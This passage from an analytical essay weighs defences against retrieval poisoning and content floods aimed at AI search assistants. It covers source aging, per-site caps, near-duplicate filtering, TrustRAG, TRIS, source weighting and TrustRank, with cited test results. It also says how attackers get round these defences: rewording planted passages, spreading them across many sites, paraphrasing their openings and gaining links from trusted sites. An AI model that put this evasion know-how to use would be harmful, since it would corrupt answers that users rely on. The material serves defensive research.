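A system could respond by counting how long a site has been active rather than how long ago it was registered. It could restart the count if a dormant site suddenly became busy or changed its subject. Google's application describes a similar method for links, in which the search engine would estimate when a domain changed its focus and discount links from before that date. Search Engine Roundtable's *Updated Google Patent Hints At Linkage Penalties and Site Expiry* notes that this is why many people who buy a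 site keep its style and subject. A buyer running a campaign could do the same, then add campaign pages gradually.

Source aging therefore works best against hastily assembled campaigns. It would do little against the Pravda network, because any site already online when Viginum exposed the network in February 2024 was over a year old by NewsGuard's audit in March 2025 and would have had its full bonus.

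A discount on new sources also misses posts on established platforms if the system checks only the age of the site. Checking the age of the account would catch some of these posts, but assistants may not be able to see when an account was created, and the vendor in the Fudan team's test already had accounts with a posting history.

### Witnesses, new outlets and breaking news

The strongest reason for caution is the cost to honest newcomers during a major event. Suppose somebody who saw an explosion publishes a detailed account on a ten-day-old site, and it matches a user's question with a similarity of 0.90. Established news sites publish brief reports that match at 0.60:

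Witness: 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.03 = 0.66

News report: 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.72

The weaker reports rank above the witness's account, and ten of them would keep it from reaching the model. The same calculation stops a flood of new pages, because nothing in the formula distinguishes a witness from a manipulator.

Breaking news is also where planted pages did best in the Abu Dhabi trial. Source aging would help once established outlets began reporting. A news report at 0.60 would outrank any page on a day-old site, since even a page that matched the question perfectly would score only 0.703. Before the first report, however, a planted page would still come first because it would have no competition. After that report, planted pages could still fill any places the news reports left empty.

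A shorter wait for news would be fairer to witnesses but would protect much less against manipulation. If sites earned their full age bonus in ten days, the witness's account would score 0.93 and come first. But seven in ten of the malicious domains in Mashood and Nabeel's data were more than a week old when scanners detected them, so they would also have had at least 70% of the bonus.

Supporters of source aging can reply that witnesses don't need their own sites. They can post on an established platform, or reporters can quote them on a news site that keeps its full bonus. But manipulators can use those platforms just as easily, and press coverage takes time and is unreliable where few reporters work. A system could also lift the delay when established news sites link to a new one, much as Google proposed to check for mentions in the news. This seems the most promising compromise, though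 manipulators can mislead journalists too, as activists did after the Sutherland Springs shooting.

A new site has little to add when someone wants a bank's login page or an airline's telephone number, because the correct answer is nearly always on a site that has existed for years. For these questions a system could apply the 90-day factor to the whole score, which would push new phishing sites far down the results with little harm to honest publishers. Hijacked sites would still get through. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025), which studied phishing over 39 months, found that about a third of the domains were existing sites that attackers had broken into. Blocklists took a median of 86 days to detect those, compared with 16 days for domains the attackers had registered themselves.

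## Whether limits on repetition can stop a flood

Source aging gives no protection once a campaign's sites are old enough to earn the full bonus. But the campaign's pages still repeat the same message, so a system can limit repetition instead. A diversity constraint caps how much of the retrieved set may come from one source or repeat one text. The system can apply it without judging whether a claim is true or how old a page really is.

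### Caps on pages from one site

The simplest constraint is a cap on the number of pages taken from each site. The system goes down its ranked list and skips any page from a site that has reached the limit. In the earlier example, ten new pages filled all ten places and left an excellent year-old page in eleventh. If one site published all ten and the limit is two, the system takes only two of them and the old page moves up to third.

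A publisher can get around this cap with five sites that carry two pages each. At less than $10 a domain, the five sites cost under $50 a year. The American Sunlight Project counted 97 sites in the Pravda network. A network of 150 sites, about one and a half times that size, has thirty times as many as it needs to get around the cap.

The cap works better if the system counts related sites as one source. It could link sites that have the same owner, publish the same text or post at the same times. If it linked all 150, the network would get two places out of ten. But each site it failed to link would get two places of its own, so missing one site would give the network four places, and missing four would let it fill all ten again.

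Pravda's sites copy the same articles, which makes them fairly easy to link to one another. A more careful operator could hide the connection by using several registrars, staggering the posts and rewording the text. Honest sites can also look linked, since one company may own dozens of local newspapers that print many of the same stories. On large platforms, a cap would have cut the Fudan team's 20 posts on Sohu to two, but it would also treat thousands of unconnected Reddit users as one source.

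### Removing copies

A system can also collapse near-duplicates by comparing text fingerprints, grouping the pages that match closely, and keeping one from each group. A common measure of overlap is the number of distinct words two pages share divided by the number that appear in either page. If two pages have 100 distinct words each and share 80, the overlap is 80/120, or 0.67.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested how well this works against rewording. They had a language model write sets of six passages that all supported the same false answer. Some sets were near-identical copies, while others used different wording, with an average overlap of about 0.3. They also tried a filter that compares meaning through embeddings, and checked how often it wrongly matched two honest passages on the same topic:

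| Filter | Sets of copies caught | Reworded sets caught | Honest pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap of 0.60 or more | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| Similarity in meaning of 0.90 or more | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 or more | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 or more | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The 0.95 threshold may be a worse compromise than it looks, because the last column counts pairs of pages, and ten pages form 45 pairs. If all ten were honest pages on one topic, the filter would wrongly match about one pair at 0.95 and five at 0.90.

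Rewording also makes a flood more persuasive. In a second test, Lee and Kim gave Qwen 2.5 72B ten passages, including six hostile ones and two that supported the correct answer. The model gave the planted answer 4.0% of the time when the six were copies and 22.8% when they were reworded. The copies still did damage, because the model mostly declined to answer or gave some other wrong answer. But a publisher who wants to plant a particular claim has a reason to vary the wording even without a filter, and a language model makes that easy.

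### Choosing pages that differ

Maximal marginal relevance, a method from 1998, penalises similarity without setting a fixed threshold. The system picks the best page first. For each later place, it scores every remaining page again:

score = w × ranking score − (1 − w) × greatest similarity to any page already chosen

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value gives more variety. Take w = 0.7 and the ranking scores from the earlier example, 0.72 for each mediocre new page and 0.63 for the excellent old one. A new page takes first place. The similarities in this table are illustrative:

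| Candidate for second place | Ranking score | Similarity to the first page | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the first page | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.204 |
| Reworded version | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.264 |
| Excellent old page | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.261 |

The old page easily beats the copy but narrowly loses to the reworded version. It would lose every later place too, because the formula counts only the greatest similarity and so penalises the ninth reworded page no more than the second. Setting w to 0.5 would let the old page in, but would also remove more good pages for resembling other good pages.

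Li, Guo and Xu (2026) argue in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* that methods like maximal marginal relevance reduce redundancy but don't necessarily remove a group of differently worded pages that support one another. Yet the old page came very close to winning here, so maximal marginal relevance should still make it harder for a flood to succeed.

### Keeping places for older pages

A search system can diversify its results by date as well as by text. Researchers at the Russian search company Yandex designed such a system for queries that people make for different reasons. On the day Michael Jackson died, for example, many people who typed his name wanted the news, but others still wanted his discography.

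*Recency Ranking by Diversification of Result Set* describes the method. Assessors labelled 4,000 queries with the probability that users wanted recent pages: 0.95 for a query strictly about a current event, 0.75 if the event was the main interest, 0.25 if there was some chance of it, and otherwise 0. A model learned to predict this probability from about 30 signals, such as sudden growth in a phrase's use in searches and news. The system then made two lists, one of ordinary results and one of results no more than three days old. It filled each place with the page that added most to the chance of satisfying the user:

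gain = sum over both needs of: P(user has this need) × P(pages above have not met it) × P(this page meets it)

As more fresh pages appear, the second term shrinks for the need they serve, so the next older page becomes more valuable. A simplified case shows how this divides ten places. Suppose that every page serves only one of the two needs and has a 50% chance of meeting it:

| Probability that the user wants fresh pages | Places for fresh pages | Places for older pages |
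|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 7 | 3 |

Even for a query that is almost certainly about the news, a flood of new pages could take only seven places. In the places for older pages, newness would earn no bonus, so the excellent old page would outrank any number of mediocre ones. Waiting for the hostile pages to age wouldn't help the publisher much.

Yandex's own version was less strict, because its ordinary results could include new pages. To guarantee room for older pages, a system would have to exclude new ones from the second list. It would also need a reliable estimate of the probability, which a burst of hostile pages might distort, as with Yahoo's classifier.

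Yandex tested the method on live traffic for 13 days in March 2011, with about 10 million queries in each group. The share of queries with no clicks on results fell from 33.65% to 32.77%, and the share with a click on the first result rose from 44.22% to 45.31%. These small but statistically significant gains suggest that reserving places need not annoy users, though the test is 15 years old and did not measure resistance to manipulation.

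### Comparing what the pages support

Other defences start after retrieval and look for disagreement among the pages. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early one, RobustRAG, designed to stop one bad passage from taking over an answer. The model answers the question from each passage separately. The system extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per passage, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again.

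On questions about recent news, with one hostile passage among ten, this defence reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG against a small Mistral model from 80% to 15%. Accuracy without an attack was 71% with the defence and 69% without it. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the hostile passage contained. With five hostile passages among the ten, they could not prove this for any question.

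The method works only if useful honest passages outnumber hostile ones. This is harder to achieve than an honest majority, because irrelevant pages don't support the right answer. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 70% of retrieved documents don't directly contain the right answer. If only three pages in ten contain it, four hostile pages would outnumber them.

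Zhou and colleagues measured how the protection fades. They used Llama 3.1 8B, retrieved five passages for each general-knowledge question, and planted between one and five hostile ones. The table shows how often the model gave the false answer:

| Hostile passages planted | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 46% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 63% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 75% | 1% |
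| 5 | 98% | 83% | 2% |

RobustRAG also lowered accuracy from 71% to 61% when there was no attack. Li and colleagues found that attacks on another model succeeded 23% of the time when one of five retrieved passages was hostile, 52% with two and 59% with three. They planted only three reworded passages per question, yet all three reached the top five in 53% of cases. A few pages can therefore supply most of what the model reads, even if they are a tiny share of the collection.

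A better way of counting pages cannot fully solve this. *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system cannot guarantee a correct answer from a mostly hostile set of pages without an outside source of truth. If nine pages make a claim and one contradicts it, the pages alone don't show which is false. Choudhary and colleagues consider hostile majorities impractical because publishing and maintaining many pages is expensive. With a strong recency bonus, however, one person could keep ten new pages in the results by adding about 1.4 a day. Netcraft's tests fit their view somewhat better, since the typical bad answer contained one malicious link among about seven.

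These methods are therefore most promising after a cap or a reserve of older pages has reduced the flood to a minority of the retrieved pages. Xiang and colleagues likewise recommend reducing the number of hostile passages during retrieval before applying RobustRAG. Limiting a network to two places out of ten would leave eight for other sources, though whether enough of those contained the right answer would depend on how well other publishers had covered the subject.

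### Removing suspicious groups

TrustRAG's results in the table barely worsen as hostile passages are added, because it treats close agreement as a warning sign. It divides the passages into two clusters by meaning and removes a cluster if its members are too similar in both meaning and wording. The language model then generates what it can about the question from its training, compares this with the remaining passages, and chooses the more reliable source.

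This last step explains how TrustRAG could succeed with five hostile passages, even though a filter alone would have had no good passages to keep. Llama 3.1 8B answered 70% of these questions correctly from memory. But an assistant usually searches because the model's memory lacks the answer or may be out of date. On a question about last week, that memory would be no help, or would lead TrustRAG to choose an outdated answer over a correct new report. TrustRAG's result is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle floods on questions that need recent information.

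A newer filter has a similar limitation. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, retrieve 50 passages, sort them into three clusters with a second embedding model, and keep the largest cluster. They then discard any passage whose opening closely repeats the question. An optional third step asks a language model whether each remaining passage contradicts what it knows. The table gives results for the first two steps, with five hostile passages planted per question:

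| Question set | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy under attack, before and after | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% → 3% | 33% → 74% | 76% |
| HotpotQA | 87% → 14% | 13% → 58% | 74% |
| MS MARCO | 64% → 4% | 32% → 76% | 82% |

Most of the protection came from the second step, which works because PoisonedRAG puts the question at the start of each hostile passage. An ordinary false article doesn't need to start that way. When Bin Munir and colleagues paraphrased the opening, attacks on Natural Questions succeeded 32% of the time. The third step reduced this to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. On ten questions about events after the model's training, the third step produced no judgement and let every passage through.

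TRIS held attack success at 4% with up to 20 hostile passages planted and 50 passages retrieved, though that test had only 25 questions. Bin Munir and colleagues infer that a higher share of poisoned passages can't defeat the filter as it can a majority vote, but their other results give reason for doubt. When the system retrieved only five passages, attacks succeeded 85 to 93% of the time. They attribute this to unreliable clustering of so few passages, but the five planted passages probably filled all five places, leaving no honest ones for the filter to keep. In a larger set, a flood that supplied most of the pages could form the largest cluster, which is the one TRIS keeps.

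These defences can't be ranked by success rate, because the researchers tested them with different models, attacks and numbers of passages. Xu and colleagues also found that few defences had been tested against attackers who knew how the defences worked.

### Honest pages that look alike

The main objection to all these limits is that honest news is repeated too. When an agency such as Reuters reports an earthquake, hundreds of newspapers may publish its text within the hour, creating a burst of new, nearly identical pages on many sites.

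When many pages carry the same newsroom's report, keeping only one does little harm, since the reader still gets the report. A filter that removes the whole group would remove the report too. Li and colleagues measured this risk with their own filter, CoordGuard, which looks for passages that closely resemble both one another and the question. Its strictest setting cut attack success from 58% to 17%, but removed passages in about 90% of searches that contained no attack. Accuracy without an attack fell from 33% to 19%. A milder setting kept that accuracy at 32% but let 33% of attacks succeed.

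TrustRAG's first stage also removed between 12% and 33% of honest passages when nobody had planted anything. These measurements come from general question sets. The error rate could well be higher for breaking news, where honest pages resemble one another even more.

Even collapsing copies can favour a manipulator. Suppose 100 newspapers print the same agency report and somebody publishes nine reworded false articles. A word-overlap filter reduces the newspapers to one page but keeps all nine false articles, because honest publishers have no reason to disguise their copying. A system could reduce this bias by keeping several copies of a report from sites with different owners, but a network that hid its common ownership well would get the same allowance.

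### Google's rule against scaled content

Google's rule against scaled content abuse prohibits mass-producing pages to manipulate rankings, whether people or software write them. Because the rule depends on purpose as well as repetition, a news agency can still publish thousands of reports a day. But Google has to infer the purpose from the pages and the site, and an operator can make a campaign look like an ordinary news business.

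Google introduced the rule in March 2024 and announced the following month that low-quality, unoriginal content in its results had fallen by 45%. That figure combined the effects of the rule and of changes to ranking, and Google did not explain how it measured the reduction, so the figure is weak evidence of how many mass publishers Google caught under the rule.

Evidence from AI assistants is also thin. Alyukov and colleagues ran their audit about a year after the rule took effect. Gemini's clean record on the Pravda network is consistent with successful enforcement by Google, but ChatGPT, whose results barely overlap with Google's, did equally well. Most citations of the network came from Copilot, which relies on Microsoft's Bing. A penalty in Google's index doesn't remove a page from another company's, so each assistant depends on how well its search provider deals with mass publishing.

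## Whether weighting pages by their origin can stop a flood

A cap on pages per site fails if a network can hide that its sites belong together. Provenance weighting scores a page by who published it and that publisher's record, so it doesn't depend on finding the connection. If one owner sets up 150 sites with no record, each gets little weight.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple version. They multiplied each page's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source: 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, for example, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs and 0.35 for unknown sources. These weights can also be applied to the total scores from the earlier example. Suppose the excellent old page is on an established news site and the mediocre new pages are on unknown sites:

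Old page: 0.63 × 0.75 = 0.47

New page: 0.72 × 0.35 = 0.25

A thousand such pages would each score about 0.25. Even a page published today that matched the question perfectly would score only 0.35, so an unknown site couldn't outrank the old page through volume, newness or clever wording. Waiting helps under source aging, but it wouldn't help here, because a site doesn't earn a good record just by existing.

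Data voids remain a problem because, if only unknown sites have written about a subject, the weights lower all their scores equally and the order stays the same. The system would need to set a minimum score and tell the user it had found no reliable source if no page reached that score.

### Trust that spreads along links

Nobody can check every site by hand. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed checking a few and letting trust spread from them along links, on the assumption that good sites seldom link to bad ones. A site's trust is:

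trust = 0.85 × (sum over the sites that link to it of: their trust ÷ number of sites they link to) + 0.15 × seed share

The hand-checked good sites, called seeds, divide a total seed share of 1 equally between them. Every other site has a seed share of 0. Suppose the only seed is a newspaper, A, which links only to a local news site, B, which links only to a charity, C:

| Site | Calculation | Trust |
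|---|---|---|
| A, the seed | 0.15 × 1 | 0.1500 |
| B | 0.85 × 0.1500 | 0.1275 |
| C | 0.85 × 0.1275 | 0.1084 |

Trust falls by 15% with each link. It also divides between links, so if A linked to ten sites, B would get only 0.01275.

Under TrustRank, a thousand new sites that link only to one another have no trust, because no trusted site links to them. This is the main difference from PageRank, the older method that TrustRank builds on. PageRank gives every page a small score of its own, so a thousand pages that link to one target can raise the target's score.

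A single careless link weakens the protection. If C links to a hostile site, D, then D gets 0.85 × 0.1084, or 0.092. If D then exchanges links with a helper site and neither links anywhere else, trust circulates between them and D rises to 0.33, more than the newspaper has. A thousand helpers would raise D no further than one does, so the hostile publisher benefits from getting the link from C rather than from publishing many pages.

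Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine. They checked 1,250 by hand and chose 178 of them as seeds, all run by an identifiable body such as a government, university or company. They then divided all the sites into 20 bands by rank and examined a sample from each. The top five TrustRank bands contained almost no spam, while nearly 20% of the usable sample in PageRank's second band was spam. A single researcher checked both the seeds and the sample, which could have biased the result.

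The test also showed that a good site can receive no trust if no other site links to it. No other site linked to 13.2 million of the sites (43%), so these had zero trust unless they were seeds. A new local newspaper would therefore start with the same score as a new spam site.

### Ratings by people

Organisations such as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check rate the reliability of news sites directly, so their ratings don't depend on links. A system that used NewsGuard's very low score for the Pravda network could push the network's known sites far down the results.

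The main limit on weighting pages by their origin is that too few sites have been rated. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, matched the news sites that AI assistants cited to a list of 11,520 websites compiled from several organisations' ratings. The list covered 81% of news citations, but news made up only 9% of all citations. The assistants cited 83,533 sites in total, so the list could not have covered more than 14% of them. All other sites would need a default weight, which would largely decide how the system treats new publishers, whether honest or manipulative.

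Giving each outlet a single score is also crude, because an outlet's authority varies by subject. Language models already account for this to some extent. In tests for *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, models recommending papers chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health and 19% of the time when it was computer vision.

### What source weights have achieved in tests

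Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested their weights with ten questions on 120 health documents, ten of them hostile. The share of the top five results that were relevant rose from 48% to 72%. Hostile documents fell only from 16 of the 50 results to 14 (32% to 28%), and results for two questions got worse. This is a weak result for a test in which every hostile document was correctly labelled and had a weight of 0.30 or 0.40. A likely reason is that the system reordered only the 15 documents most similar to each question, which may have included too few from better sources. When the researchers gave hostile documents false labels, the weights suppressed them less.

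The benefit also depended on how widely the weights varied. On four of the questions, the original weights raised the relevant share from 50% to 80%, but a narrower range raised it only to 55%. A mild discount is therefore unlikely to help much, but a heavy one does more harm to good pages from low-rated sources.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, dealt with volume more directly by giving each source one vote, however many pages it has. The model answers the question separately from each source's pages, and each vote counts according to the source's estimated reliability:

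weight of vote = number of sources × reliability − 1

In one example, six sources were asked when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would begin. Three had no answer. Two, with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, gave November 2018. The other, with an estimated reliability of 0.89, gave the correct answer, November 2017. The two wrong answers had a combined weight of 1.48, compared with 4.34 for the correct one.

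At those weights, eight sources like the worst one would outvote the good one. But the system lets only the four most reliable sources with an answer vote. The good source takes one of those places, so at most three of the eight could vote, with a combined weight of 1.68. This limit protects against a flood of sites, provided the reliability estimates are right.

To estimate reliability, the system first gives all sources an equal vote on a set of test questions. It then measures how often each source agreed with the winning answers, adjusts the weights and repeats the process. In a simulation with nine sources, each right either 90% or 10% of the time, the method still worked with as many as seven hostile sources, while equal voting failed with more than four.

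However, the first round is a plain majority vote. If most of the sources belong to one network and give the same false answers, the system will start by treating those answers as true and rate the network as reliable. The method could hardly have worked with seven such sources out of nine, so the simulated sources probably disagreed with one another more than Pravda's sites would. Starting from a few hand-checked sources, as TrustRank does, would reduce this risk.

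Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, used the search ranking itself as the measure of reliability. The model answers from each page separately, and a second model checks which answers contradict each other. The system keeps the largest group of pages without a contradiction and settles ties in favour of higher-ranked pages. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini on questions about recent news, with one hostile page among ten:

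| Method | No attack | Hostile page ranked first | Hostile page ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

These hostile pages contained hidden instructions, though the researchers report similar trends for pages with false claims. The method improves on RobustRAG mainly by losing less accuracy when there is no attack. Its mathematical guarantee assumes that at most a fifth of the pages are hostile, so it doesn't cover a flood that fills the results.

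A recency bonus would cause a further problem, because it raises new pages whether or not they are reliable. A defence that gives more weight to higher-ranked pages would then favour new pages too. Shen and colleagues' version for 50 pages samples higher-ranked pages more often, with the weight falling by 10% at each place. If a flood of new pages took the top ten places, it would have 65% of the total weight.

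Some systems assess the claim instead of the publisher. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that breaks documents into single statements and uses a language model to score the credibility of each. The method outperformed earlier ones on three sets of questions that require several steps of reasoning. Scoring each statement could catch a false sentence on a respected site, which a source weight would miss. But, as with TrustRAG, the model's own knowledge is a poor check on recent claims.

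Source weights can also lose their effect after retrieval, because repetition can override a model's preference for credible sources. Schuster and colleagues developed a correction that reduced this repetition bias by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. A system that weights sources in its ranking would probably need a similar correction in the model that writes the answer.

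### What a signature can prove

All of these methods depend on identifying who published a page, which a digital signature can do. The publisher signs the page with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the page came from that publisher and that nobody has changed it since.

Signatures would help against impersonation, to which language models seem vulnerable. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* found that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when given the outlet's name, but only 53% when given its handle on X. If models rely on familiar wording, they may favour an impostor using a familiar name over a real account with an unfamiliar handle.

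A signature doesn't make a claim true, and a manipulator can sign pages as easily as a newspaper can. A new key has no record, so it should get no more weight than a new website. Signatures make it harder for others to pass off pages as a publisher's, but the system still has to decide how much weight the publisher's record deserves. Small publishers may be slow to adopt signatures, so treating unsigned pages as suspect would hurt many honest sites.

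### How bad sites borrow trust

TrustRank's assumption that good sites seldom link to bad ones was never fully reliable. Gyöngyi and colleagues described spammers who posted links on unmoderated message boards, or who offered something useful, such as copies of software manuals, to attract links to a site that also promoted spam.

The Pravda network has gained links from more respectable places, such as Wikipedia, where DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found 1,907 links on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. Russian and Ukrainian pages had 79% of them, and English pages had 133. Wikipedia tags its outgoing links to ask search engines not to count them as endorsements, so these links may pass on little trust directly. But people who copy a reference from Wikipedia into their own articles may create links without that tag.

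The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) looked at the rest of the web. According to ISD's *Link by link* (2025), 919 sites outside the network linked to its articles between July 2024 and July 2025. Researchers read one linking page from each of the 303 that published in English:

| How the page treated the Pravda article | Share of pages |
|---|---|
| As a credible source | 81% |
| Mentioned its Russian origin but not the operation behind it | 11% |
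| Challenged it and identified the operation | 3% |
| Linked to it only in a comment section or similar | 5% |

Most of the sites that linked to the network published commentary, but the pages that treated it as credible included articles in *The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes*. Thirty-four sites with more than a million visits a month treated it as credible.

ISD points out that a search engine may count a link as a sign of trust even if the article refutes the page it links to. A language model could read the surrounding text and ignore critical links, but this would barely help here, because only 3% of the pages challenged the source. Most of the writers seem to have been fooled, so software that judges trust by their links would wrongly rate the source as trustworthy.

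The damage may still be small. A large newspaper links to thousands of sites, so under TrustRank each gets a tiny share of the newspaper's trust. ISD also didn't measure whether the links improved the network's ranking, and it had earlier found that popular chatbots rarely cite Pravda links. Direct ratings would avoid the problem, but they wouldn't help with a new address until raters had connected it to the network.

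### Strangers on trusted sites

A manipulator may not need a link if the trusted site lets anyone post. In Liu and colleagues' survey, an average of 8.2 of each assistant's ten most-cited sites accepted posts from ordinary users. A high score for such a site applies to the platform and is little guide to the person who wrote the page. Gyöngyi and colleagues had to leave 22 of their 1,000 sample sites out of their evaluation for a similar reason: each hosted personal pages by too many people to be classed as either good or bad.

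Scoring accounts separately would be fairer. Hwang and colleagues tried this on an X account that shares breaking news. They checked 244 of its posts by hand, and 74% were true. Their system, which compared the posts with Google News results, estimated 66%. It judged individual claims correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 93 to 95% for claims by two well-known politicians, because less had been published about the account's recent claims.

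Breaking news is hard to score even when it comes from an account with hundreds of posts, and a new account has no record to score. An established account can also change hands. Hwang and colleagues warn that a hacked account could publish many false claims before its score fell. A system could watch for sudden changes in behaviour, as with dormant domains, but an account covering a sudden disaster would show much the same change.

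A system can score individual sections of newspapers and other sites with editors. A publisher may rent part of its site to a company that fills it with product reviews, which then benefit from the newsroom's reputation. Google's rule against site reputation abuse, announced in March 2024 alongside its rule on scaled content, prohibits outside material placed on a site mainly to exploit its ranking. It exempts places designed for users' posts, such as forums and comment sections. The rule could therefore cover a planted shopping guide on a newspaper's site, but not a 13-word recommendation in an old Reddit thread.

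### Who gains and who loses

A strong preference for trusted publishers could leave assistants with very few sources. Yang measured how far this had already gone, using 366,087 citations from 12 AI search models. They came from AI Search Arena, a website where people compared two models' answers to their own questions between March and May 2025. The table covers only citations of news outlets:

| Provider | Share going to its 20 most-cited outlets | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
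|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 67.3% | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Google | 31.9% | 26.3% | 0.8% |
| Perplexity | 28.5% | 23.6% | 1.2% |

Reuters received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations, and the Associated Press received 12.2%. OpenAI also had the largest share of citations to outlets with high reliability ratings, at 96%, compared with 90 to 92% for the other two providers. Providers that concentrate their citations on fewer outlets may also cite more reliable ones, but three providers are too few to establish that, and agreements with publishers or different search systems could also explain the gap.

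The political figures also require caution. Yang classified outlets by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared them on Twitter, not by what they published, and most citations went to outlets in the centre. We cannot tell how much of the imbalance comes from the assistants without knowing how many relevant articles each side had published. Some of it may come from the models' preferences for particular outlets. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* found that these preferences largely determined which news stories models selected, and that telling the models to ignore them had little effect.

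Publishers outside the English-speaking world could lose the most. Some of the outlets the assistants cited most are unrated, including China's 163.com, Russia's RBC and the Spanish sports paper *AS*. If raters haven't covered sites of that size, they are unlikely to have covered a local paper in Latvian or Swahili. TrustRank's evaluation had the same gap, since the researchers could not judge 43 sites, mostly East Asian, because they had no English translation. Yang also cites an audit of Copilot before Taiwan's 2024 presidential election, which found that Copilot heavily favoured British and American sources in all five languages tested.

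A system could reduce this harm by choosing seeds and raters in each language, and by giving unrated sites a moderate weight until there is evidence against them. But this would also make manipulation easier in the languages where checking is weakest.

Whoever sets the weights gains influence over what people read. AI companies have commercial interests in the result. In Liu and colleagues' survey, Tencent's assistant Yuanbao cited Tencent's own sites at 6.3 times the rate of other assistants. Outside raters are more independent but can have their own biases. Publishing the criteria and letting sites appeal would make errors easier to correct, although manipulators can also learn from detailed criteria what to imitate.

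### Telling the user or changing the order

An assistant could show readers the information it has about a source instead of using it only to rank pages. For example, it could note that an answer rests on one page from a ten-day-old site with no reliability rating. This would help most in a data void, where reordering the results achieves nothing. It would also let readers see a witness's account of an explosion, with a warning, when a heavy ranking penalty would have hidden it.

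The evidence suggests that users may not act on such notes. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, Yang found no significant link between the reliability of the cited outlets and which answer people preferred. People tended to prefer longer answers. Yang also cites an experiment by Li and Aral in which adding citations increased people's trust in an answer whether or not the citations were valid. But neither study tested a clear warning, and people who ignore an outlet's name in a list of links may still react to a sentence that says the outlet belongs to a propaganda network.

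ISD has built a browser extension that shows such a warning on Pravda's sites, but the user has to install it and then open the page. A warning inside the answer would reach more people. When DFRLab tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in early 2025, none included a warning, even though their sources included reports that exposed the network.

An assistant should leave out a fake bank login page rather than show it with a warning, because one careless click can cause harm. A system also can't just give the language model a source's details and rely on its judgement. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* found that models often gave a news outlet different credit depending on whether its age appeared as a number of years or as its founding year.
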